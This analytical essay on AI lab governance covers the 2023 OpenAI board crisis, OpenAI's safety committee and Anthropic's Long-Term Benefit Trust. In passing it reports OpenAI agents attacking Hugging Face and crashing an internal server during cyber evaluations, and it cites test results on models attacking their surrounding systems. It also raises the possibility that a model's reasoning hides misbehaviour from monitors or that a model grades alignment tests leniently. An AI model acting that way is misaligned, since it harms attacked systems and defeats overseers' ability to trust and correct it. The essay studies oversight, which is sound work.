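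Murati had meanwhile started trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third leader in three days.

On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team, and it was ready to take the rest of the staff. By the usual count, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow them unless the board stepped down. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

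Many employees also had money at stake. The Information reported that the dismissal had endangered a planned share sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion. Such a sale lets staff of a private company turn their shares into cash. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Others surely believed that he was the best person to run the company, and it is impossible to tell from a signature which of these reasons an employee had.

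The directors agreed late on Tuesday to reinstate Altman. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman agreed to an inquiry into the events. Microsoft received a non-voting observer on the board. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman said the company had lost no employees or customers.

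### What the directors had against Altman

Toner has given the fullest account from the directors' side. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, she testified that the dismissal had "no one single cause" but followed a pattern of behavior related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). In a 2024 interview with The TED AI Show, she accused him of withholding information for years, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and sometimes lying outright. She also rejected a popular theory that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board (Fortune, 2024).

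Toner's best-known example is that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. This example is weaker than it sounds, because the company saw the launch as a low-key research preview and outside developers had been able to use the underlying model for months. A less famous complaint from the same interview is more serious for a safety check. Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell whether those processes worked.

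McCauley, who had joined the board in November 2018, testified by video. The Mendocino Voice (2026) described her as nervous and at times halting. She explained her position more clearly in a 2024 essay in The Economist, written with Toner. They wrote that they had dismissed Altman to rescue OpenAI's system of self-regulation, and concluded that companies cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit.

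Sutskever set out his evidence in a 52-page memo after the outside directors asked him for screenshots. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought dismissal was the right response. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

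The questioning showed that he had checked little of the memo. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and he relied on her for several other claims.

| Subject of Sutskever's claim | His source | Someone who could have confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran | Murati, recounting a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap | Lightcap |
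| What Altman told Murati about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's screenshots | Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had cited |
| Retaliation against Murati after she criticised Altman | Murati's screenshots | Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings |
| Why Brockman had left an earlier employer | Murati | Brockman |

Sutskever did not speak to any of these four people about the claims. He said he hadn't thought to, and that he had fully believed Murati. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several other employees, but he did not know whether they had. He now regards secondhand knowledge as a reason to investigate further.

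Murati has since confirmed some of it. She testified that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts her testimony about his false claim that lawyers had cleared a model to skip the company's Deployment Safety Board. The directors had two senior witnesses who agreed, but much of what Sutskever knew came from Murati, so any mistake she made in 2023 would have carried over into his memo. Toner's own dealings with Altman were separate evidence.

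Altman denies the accusation. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he called himself an honest and trustworthy businessman, said he had not been trying to deceive the board, and spoke of "misunderstandings". *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when he was pressed about what former colleagues had said of him, he mostly asked for the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it.

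None of these witnesses is neutral. Altman was a defendant, while Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies of their own. But Sutskever still owned OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, which gave him a financial reason to protect the company's reputation, so his testimony that Altman had lied is more believable. The court did not settle the argument. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

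### The law firm's review

Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee the promised inquiry, and in December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the old board's announcement had accurately described its decision and reasons. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and partners. It also found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company, and that they had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" in dismissing him, but that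 his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The new board then declared its full confidence in Altman and restored his seat as a director. It also added three outside directors with corporate and nonprofit experience, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy. Two months later it created a safety committee.

Critics objected first to the secrecy. OpenAI released only its own summary (OODA Loop, 2024), and The New Yorker reported in 2026 that many employees and executives had expected a written report that never came out. Altman recalled that the new directors received oral briefings, but someone involved in the inquiry disputed this. In response to the summary, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that deception and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. The committee was also in an awkward position because Taylor and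 Summers had joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he deserved dismissal would have reopened that settlement.

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, though he felt too removed from the investigation to vouch for it. The summary is not a whitewash, since a committee that wanted only to clear Altman would be unlikely to have published a finding that the old board's accusation accurately described its reasons. Taylor also told reporters that the old directors had acted in good faith.

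But OpenAI did not publish any finding on whether Altman had lied. The phrase "did not mandate removal" sets a low bar for a chief executive, because a board can have good reason to dismiss someone without having to do so. The finding on safety is also narrow, because directors can lose trust in what they hear about safety processes without believing that any particular product is dangerous. Toner describes roughly this situation. Losing that trust is the more worrying problem for a board that will one day have to judge whether managers are relying too much on AI.

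### Why four votes were not enough

The directors had the legal authority they needed. Altman lost his job as soon as they voted, no court reversed the decision, and a law firm working for their successors agreed that they had been entitled to act. They still had a majority after Sutskever changed his mind. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could outvote him three to one. The three could have kept Shear as chief executive and accepted the resignations.

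The board was much weaker on evidence it could show to anyone else. The memo depended heavily on one executive, and publishing it would have exposed her while she was working to bring Altman back. Altman's side could easily have attacked an unchecked claim about someone's departure from an earlier job, and that claim would have made the better-supported ones look careless too.

That left the directors with a phrase about candour and no example to support it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that nobody had clearly explained the dismissal to him and called the episode "amateur city", according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). Employees had to choose between supporting a leader they knew and accepting an accusation without details. WilmerHale later found the statement accurate, but that did not help the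 directors in November, when they had to persuade people that the accusation was serious.

The board's choice of successor also failed immediately. The directors chose Murati, who had complained about Altman, perhaps assuming that she would therefore want to replace him, but she wanted stability more. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), Toner testified that Murati had watched to see which way the wind was blowing without realising that she was the one who decided it. Her replacement, Shear, had no following inside the company, and dozens of people announced their resignations when he took over.

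The directors' biggest problem was that the company's most valuable people could leave. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and he stayed off the internet for most of that weekend. Microsoft then offered the staff jobs where they would have kept their colleagues, their leader and the same supplier of computing power. Without that offer, the threat by seven hundred people to quit would have been much easier to resist.

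These weaknesses all came partly from secrecy. The directors could not check the memo without questioning Altman's subordinates, or win over Microsoft, his most important business partner, without telling it their plan. Any of these people might have warned him, and Sutskever expected that a warning would end the attempt to remove him. The directors avoided that danger by keeping the plan secret, but this left nobody outside the boardroom ready to defend the decision.

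### Whether a better board would have won

One reading of the case is that the power was good but the board used it clumsily. Sutskever himself called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". An analyst quoted by CIO Dive welcomed the new directors as the "adults", in contrast to the earlier "odd group of academics and technologists".

An experienced board would probably have hired outside lawyers before the vote, had them interview the witnesses Sutskever named, and put its reasons in writing with two or three examples that would hold up under hostile scrutiny. It would have made sure the new chief executive meant to stay. It might have given Microsoft a few hours' notice and a person to call.

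An inquiry takes weeks, and the directors might not have had that long. Toner says that in October 2023 Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board after she published a paper he disliked. Sutskever confirmed that he had discussed her removal with Altman and supported it at some point, and he considered the paper close to "obviously inappropriate". If an ally of Altman had replaced Toner, his critics would have lost their majority, holding three of six votes, and might have been unable to act on the inquiry's findings.

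A stronger reason to doubt that better preparation would have been enough is that Murati and Sutskever, who knew the case against Altman better than anyone, both signed the letter for his return. She had supplied much of the evidence and he had written it up. They had not come to think Altman honest, since both repeated their criticism under oath years later. Sutskever called his reversal a "Hail Mary" because he felt the company would otherwise be destroyed. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted. If the two best-informed executives preferred a chief executive they distrusted to the collapse of the company, a better memo would not have persuaded the other 700.

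A competent board would still have had better odds. If the board had published an example or two to support its decision, some employees might have waited for an inquiry before signing, and Microsoft might have been slower to offer them jobs. The board's incompetence helps explain why it lost in four days, but a careful board might still have lost.

### Whether the staff were right

The other reading is that the system worked, because the people who knew the company best corrected a bad decision. Staff who see a chief executive every week have information that part-time directors lack, and 97 percent is a very large majority. The company survived and grew. According to California Insider, Altman testified that he came back out of concern for OpenAI's mission and staff, and that he doubted anyone would get another chance to build an AI laboratory organised this way.

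The mission-based argument for reinstating Altman is stronger than the directors' defenders usually admit. If the board had refused to give way, most of the researchers would have gone to Microsoft and continued similar work under a company that answered to shareholders, with no nonprofit above it. On that Tuesday, taking Altman back may well have been the better choice even for a director who cared only about safety.

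Yet the same reasoning would protect almost any chief executive whose staff would follow him elsewhere, because it depends only on what would happen after the dismissal, not on what he did before it. If Altman had deceived the board about something far worse, the researchers would still have had Microsoft's offer, and the directors would still have faced mass resignations. The staff could not have judged the accusation, because few of them had seen the evidence. Their letter shows how much they valued Altman and the company, but it is very little evidence of whether he had been candid with the board.

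The settlement also changed who would decide on any future dismissal. Musk's lawyer pressed Altman on the conditions for his return, which included the old board's departure and the vetting of its replacement with Nadella's approval. Olson (2026) writes in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that a nonprofit board still controls OpenAI but now puts more pressure on it to satisfy investors, and sees "little chance of another dramatic termination".

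### When the dispute is about a model

A board asked to rule on the test decision would in some ways have an easier job. It would not need to dismiss or replace anyone, or keep its discussions secret. It could tell the managers to keep the three-week human re-check of the successor model's alignment tests. Few researchers would quit over a three-week delay, and some of those who do the checking might welcome the order. The 2023 defeat is therefore poor evidence that a board would lose this smaller dispute.

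Managers would obey the board partly because it could replace the chief executive. A chief executive who has been dismissed and reinstated, or has seen this happen at a competitor, may treat the board's instructions as negotiable. Directors who know this may avoid giving instructions that the chief executive could ignore.

The directors would also need to know that the re-check was at risk, so the dispute about candour is directly relevant. If the board heard every quarter that "human researchers review the alignment tests", while in fact one researcher now read a weekly summary, the statement would be just about true. In 2023 the directors found out about this kind of gap because two senior colleagues compared what Altman had told each of them and went to the board. Here, too, someone would have to tell the board, and would first have to notice a gradual change that no one had announced.

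If the warning did arrive, the directors would have to judge it, and their experience would help them much less than it would in judging a person's honesty. Most adults have dealt with someone who told two people different things, and screenshots can help to settle whether it happened. But a model that grades alignment tests badly can give every employee the same wrong answer, with the same reasons, for months. If a researcher told the directors that the model seemed lenient on questions about human oversight, and the managers answered with charts that the model had helped to make, few directors could tell who was right.

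A full inquiry would probably take too long to help the directors, since METR's review of Anthropic's February report took nine weeks. WilmerHale faulted OpenAI's old board for acting before it had the facts. Directors who remember that criticism may wait for proof that the model is unreliable, and training would start before they had it.

The board needs to decide beforehand who has to prove what. If directors must show that the model's grades are wrong, managers can drop the human check whenever the directors don't know enough to object. If managers must first show that the grades can be trusted, the check stays in place until they do. The board could adopt this second rule at an ordinary meeting, before any particular model or executive is in question. If it later dismissed a chief executive for breaking the rule, it would have a far better explanation than OpenAI's directors had in 2023,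 because staff would easily understand that a written rule had been broken. A chief executive could still argue that the rule was out of date, but would have to make that argument to the board before the training run.

The threat of mass resignation, which defeated the directors in 2023, may also be weakening. By OpenAI's own count, its agents now put in more workdays than its research staff. If agents could one day keep most of the research going, a board could lose many of the staff and still have a working laboratory. This could help directors who want to dismiss a chief executive, although they would still depend on outside suppliers of computing power. It would also reduce a chief executive's need for the researchers' consent. Directors who replaced a chief executive against the staff's wishes would have to rely on the models during the dispute, before anyone had finished checking the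 models' judgment.

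## OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee

If OpenAI's management rejects the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, the next body that could object is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Its members are directors and don't report to the chief executive, which gives them a freedom that the staff leaders on the advisory group lack. However, the chief executive was a member when the board created the committee.

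### From advisers to overseers

The board set up the committee on May 28, 2024, six months after the crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony) and Altman himself. Five of the company's technical leaders also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of security, preparedness and alignment science. Altman and these employees therefore outnumbered the other directors six to three. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command, joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

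After that review, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) that the board was making the committee an independent oversight body. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman, Taylor and the staff leaders were no longer members. Company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for each major release, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until management had dealt with any safety concerns. The committee had already reviewed the test results for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

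### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise it as a charity. Delaware's attorney general also represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are all of humanity. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After both attorneys general intervened, the company agreed to leave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 in return for commitments from OpenAI.

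Under those commitments, the committee belongs to the foundation, not the company. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its safety and security actions.

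Both attorneys general also secured a requirement that the company's directors consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance the two.

The committee's power to halt covers releases. Whether it can also stop a training run, or stop staff from using a model internally, depends on its approval right, which the California memorandum leaves open to two readings. The committee oversees OpenAI's safety practices in "model development and deployment", and development almost certainly includes training. But the approval right must also be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, and the only practice OpenAI had described publicly was reviewing models before release. The contract would probably settle the question, but OpenAI has not published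 it.

| Decision | Basis for the committee's power | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Explicit power to halt | Two formal requests for delay |
| Starting or continuing a training run | Approval right, if it covers development as well as release | None |
| Using a model internally | Approval right, on the same condition | None |
| Changing how staff check safety evidence | Oversight of safety "processes and practices", and perhaps the approval right | None |

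The foundation's board can also change these powers. It must give the California attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require the attorney general's consent. An attorney general who thought a change went against the charity's purpose could still sue, but the lawsuit would take far longer than a training run.

In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, called the outcome a substantial improvement on that plan. In a later assessment, the coalition still considered the restructuring a major loss for the public, but thought it crucial that the nonprofit had kept its authority over safety (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

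### The same people on both boards

For almost a year after the restructuring, every foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the company. Altman sat on both boards. If the foundation's board had wanted to remove the company's directors for neglecting safety, most of its members would have had to vote to remove themselves.

The overlap also complicates the rule about motives. A director who sits on both boards may consider shareholders' interests when the company's board discusses pricing, but not when it discusses safety. Someone therefore has to decide whether a question concerns safety before the director knows which duty applies. This can be unclear, since training schedules, for example, affect both revenue and safety. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", so a director who accepts management's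 description of a proposal as a scheduling matter could consider shareholders' interests in good faith.

The California memorandum requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards, to remind them that their duties are to the mission. Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer provide the training, so a company employee helps teach the directors when they should overrule the business.

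Other pressures would remain even if the boards were completely separate. The foundation plans to fund its charitable work from its stake in the company, which is worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that hurts the company also hurts the charity. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. Not For Private Gain argues that most directors have some business connection that could affect their judgment.

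One argument for overlapping boards is that directors who attend the company's meetings hear about its products and finances first hand, while a wholly separate foundation board might be independent but badly informed. Kolter's position is an attempt to combine independence with access to information. He has no vote on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and those of its committees, and he receives everything its directors receive, along with any extra material on safety. He is better placed than the outside directors of 2023 only if management keeps the company's board well informed.

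### Paul Christiano joins

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. That background is useful for spotting the errors that Bowkis and colleagues warn such training leaves.

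Like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment appears to satisfy Delaware's condition that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two foundation directors not be directors of the company. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. Read strictly, this could mean someone already on the nonprofit's board in 2025, though nothing suggests that the attorney general reads it that way.

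Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. He will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This prevents an obvious conflict of interest but takes an experienced evaluator off the government's evaluations.

If the four members from 2024 still serve, the committee now has five members, three of whom are also directors of the company. Kolter and Christiano would need one of those three for a majority. Their expertise probably matters more than their number of votes. A committee that hears only management's summary will rarely vote against management, and Christiano knows enough about alignment research to ask which results a person has checked.

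He will need help to find out, though. Committee members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had staff assigned to overseeing the company. The foundation could assign some without anyone's permission. The company must give the foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. But staff on loan from the company would have to go back to working for the managers they had been investigating, so the committee would do better to hire a few people of its own.

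### The delays on record

For more than a year after the committee became independent, outsiders could not tell whether it had ever used its powers. In an interview published in Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but he would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter gave more detail when he testified at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that many other releases had slipped because the committee asked for more data before its final review. He also said that management had not resisted, according to Not For Private Gain's 2026 report.

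This is better evidence than exists for any other check on OpenAI's management, and it shows that someone outside management has slowed releases more than once. But in the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter did not say which models were delayed, why, or for how long. Management's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee or that the delays did it little harm. There is no public record of the committee refusing outright to release a model, or stopping training or internal use.

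The informal delays may be the more promising kind. A committee that waits for missing data doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous, because management can't get a final review until it supplies the evidence. It makes sense to put that work on management because the committee's members are part-time and the research organisation is large.

Kolter testified two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the attack, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings.

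### Clearing Astra

The release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, is the most important decision of 2026 in which the committee should have taken part. If its approval right works as the memorandum describes, the committee must have cleared the model, or at least had the chance to object. But OpenAI did not mention the committee when it first warned about Astra on August 7, or in its posts of August 18, September 1 and September 3, the day of the release. OpenAI wrote that "we believe" Astra's safeguards were sufficient, but did not say who had made that judgment.

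Those posts therefore don't establish what the committee received, how long it had or whether it set any conditions, though the dates limit how much time it could have had. OpenAI released the model 28 days after the night of August 6, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. If the committee waited for the formal designation on September 1, it had two days. Even 28 days is less than half the time METR needed to review one section of an Anthropic Risk Report, and OpenAI was still building some of the safeguards then.

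A briefing could have included results like those OpenAI published. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests where people or programs try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, which is why the company adds separate filters. OpenAI also set traps in very hard tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Sol tried to in 56 percent of these tests and Astra in none. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

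A director could reasonably find these results encouraging, but the lower number of flags may not be entirely due to less misbehaviour. The monitors examine a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so its misbehaviour may be harder to detect. The committee could have asked OpenAI to count only the flags that the models' actions alone would have raised. If Astra still had half as many as Sol, the evidence of improvement would be much more convincing.

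Some restrictions on the release are ones a committee might impose. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI also monitors all outside use in which the model operates tools, and its monitors can stop a task automatically. The company presented these as its own measures, and outsiders cannot tell whether the committee requested any of them.

It is also unclear whether the committee requested the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI put off at the end of September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the company's own researchers had raised the concerns.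 The committee doesn't announce its requests, so a delay it had requested would look much the same from outside.

### Would the test decision reach the committee?

Suppose OpenAI's managers propose the test decision, which is to drop the human re-check and rely on the current model's grades. On paper, the proposal falls within the committee's remit. Reviewing alignment tests is a safety practice in model development, and deciding to stop reviewing them would be a company action relating to safety.

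In practice, someone inside the company would have to tell the committee. It receives briefings on major releases, technical assessments of current and future models, and reports on how models behave after release. OpenAI also said in 2024 that the committee would have regular contact with representatives of its safety and security teams. One of them might mention the change, but OpenAI's published rules don't require anyone to report that staff have stopped checking something. If no one did, the committee, like the advisory group, might not learn of it until the successor came up for release, and even then the briefing might not mention it.

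OpenAI made several choices of this sort in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity by agents linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the attack began within the week. These were all decisions about internal research practice that people close to the work could make within hours. Nothing public indicates that any of them were brought to the committee beforehand.

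OpenAI is also planning a much larger change in who does its security work. In its August post on pacing development, the company wrote that it expects models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". It would then rely on AI judgment for security, one of the three safeguards it names, along with monitoring and alignment. By any natural reading, the committee's responsibilities would cover this change. OpenAI announced it as part of its research strategy and did not indicate whether the committee had approved it or would have to.

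Kolter has the right to see safety material that goes to the company's directors, so a researcher might get the proposal to him through one of their briefings. If the committee did learn of it in time, it could order the re-check to continue as a safety measure. If managers replied that it had no authority over training, the committee could tell them that it would not approve the successor's release without the human re-check. Most companies would hesitate to spend months training a model that they might not be allowed to sell.

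That threat is weaker in this case because a company can get a great deal of value from a model without releasing it, by using it to write code, run experiments and help train the next one. By the time the committee refused a release, the successor might already have done the alignment work for the model after it. The people who used to do the re-check might have moved to other projects, and managers could offer the committee a new evaluation that the successor had graded.

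The rule about motives would help the committee less than it seems. Managers could not defend the change by saying that three weeks of delay would cost shareholders money, but the rule would let them argue that OpenAI's mission depends on staying ahead of less careful developers. The committee could point to OpenAI's Charter, which commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. But managers could answer that no rival meets that description, and directors would have to judge whether they were right.

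### The White House accord

An outside auditor could fill part of this gap. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

OpenAI already had a board committee with more than an advisory role, so the auditor matters more there. Without needing to know whether a model's grades were right, an auditor could compare the company's safety practices from one quarter to the next and list the checks that staff had shortened, sampled or dropped. In the test decision, the committee could learn of the proposal from that list, without any researcher having to bypass a manager.

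The auditor would have to work faster than auditors usually do, since a quarterly list could easily arrive after a three-week window had closed. It would also have to report directly to the committee, because if it reported to management, the managers who had dropped the re-check could keep the list from the committee.

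## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Unlike OpenAI, whose directors are appointed by a nonprofit foundation above the business, Anthropic has no parent organisation. Instead, it gave the right to choose most of its directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of up to five people who do not work for the company and have no financial stake in it. Because the trustees lose no money when a model is delayed, they can disagree with management more easily than almost anyone else with a role in the company. But nearly all their influence depends on the directors they choose, and Anthropic changed the terms of that arrangement in 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

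### A share that elects directors

Shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors partly in shares. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that these arrangements push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves by negotiating prices and terms, but the general public has no contract with an AI company, so people a dangerous model would harm can't charge the company for the risk. The directors of a public benefit corporation may consider those people, but under the usual rules nobody can vote a director out on their behalf.

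Anthropic created a special class of share, Class T, which only the trust holds and which lets the trustees elect and remove a set number of directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the terms as the company's outside lawyers, describe them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees would choose one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years in any event. It phased in the trust's power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental design and thought that a young company often works best with few people to consult.

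The Class T share carries no right to profits. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the trust has held one such share since a reverse split in September 2026, and the share's rights don't expire. The trustees vote it as a unit and can't sell it.

The LTBT is legally a purpose trust, meaning it exists to achieve an aim rather than to benefit named people, as most trusts do. Its aim, like Anthropic's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees must also see that Anthropic balances that mission against its stockholders' financial interests, so a trustee who considered only safety and ignored the cost of a delay would be neglecting part of the job.

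### The trustees

Trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have elected their colleagues and successors. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views before they appoint anyone, but don't need their consent.

The first trustees were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Paul Christiano. Only Shah, the chair, was still serving in October 2026. A later trustee, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had also left by then. Christiano, the only alignment researcher among the first trustees, now sits on the OpenAI committee that oversees safety.

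Three newer trustees serve alongside Shah. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in June 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also belongs to a group of scientists that advises the government on national security, joined in October. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26.

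The founders' position shows why it matters that the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The share counts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* come to about 1.7 billion shares for the seven founders, roughly a tenth of the company. At Anthropic's listing valuation of about $1.5 trillion, each founder's holding was worth more than $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, so most of them would not personally keep most of a gain or bear most of a loss. Still, unlike a trustee, a founder who delays a model puts a large sum at risk, including money meant for causes the founder cares about.

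### A majority that lasted 38 days

On April 14, 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. This was the first time the trust had chosen a majority of the board, with four of its seven members. The trust's other three appointees were the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former Trump White House official Chris Liddell and Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent. The majority ended on May 22, when Kreps left and the trust's appointees became three of six members.

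| Director | Role | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Other stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | Other stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investor at Spark Capital | Other stockholders |
| Reed Hastings | Lead independent director | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Member of the safety and risk committee | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Member of the safety and risk committee | The trust |
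| Seventh seat | Possible tie-breaker | The trust, with a condition |

HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust nominates the seventh director, but that nobody can appoint or remove this person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. HeadTopics is an aggregator that rewrote a CTV News story, and other accounts of the prospectus mention only that the trust elects a majority of the board. If the detail is right, the trust controls three seats outright and shares control of the seventh, which would break a tie.

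Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations but exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has most of the power to elect the board. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and it used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trust is independent of management, but its power over the board allowed the company to give a member of management a say over the trust's fourth director.

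Some accounts of the prospectus also describe the trust's majority as a majority of authorised seats, which can include vacant ones. While the seventh seat is vacant, the trust's directors can block a proposal by voting together but can't pass one on their own.

### What the trustees can do

The trust's formal powers fall into three kinds.

| Power | Source | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Electing and removing directors | Anthropic's charter | Four directors chosen between 2024 and 2026, no known removals |
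| Approving a Risk Report when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead | Responsible Scaling Policy | None |
| Requesting an outside review of a Risk Report and approving the reviewers | Responsible Scaling Policy, since April 2026 | None for the August 2026 report |

The trust's power over directors is the most secure, because Anthropic can't change its charter without a stockholder vote. The other two powers depend on a voluntary policy that the board can revise after consulting the trust. The board could remove both at an ordinary meeting, although the directors chosen by the trustees could object.

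The approval power has probably never applied, because Anthropic's Risk Reports so far have relied on the claim that its own models pose little risk.

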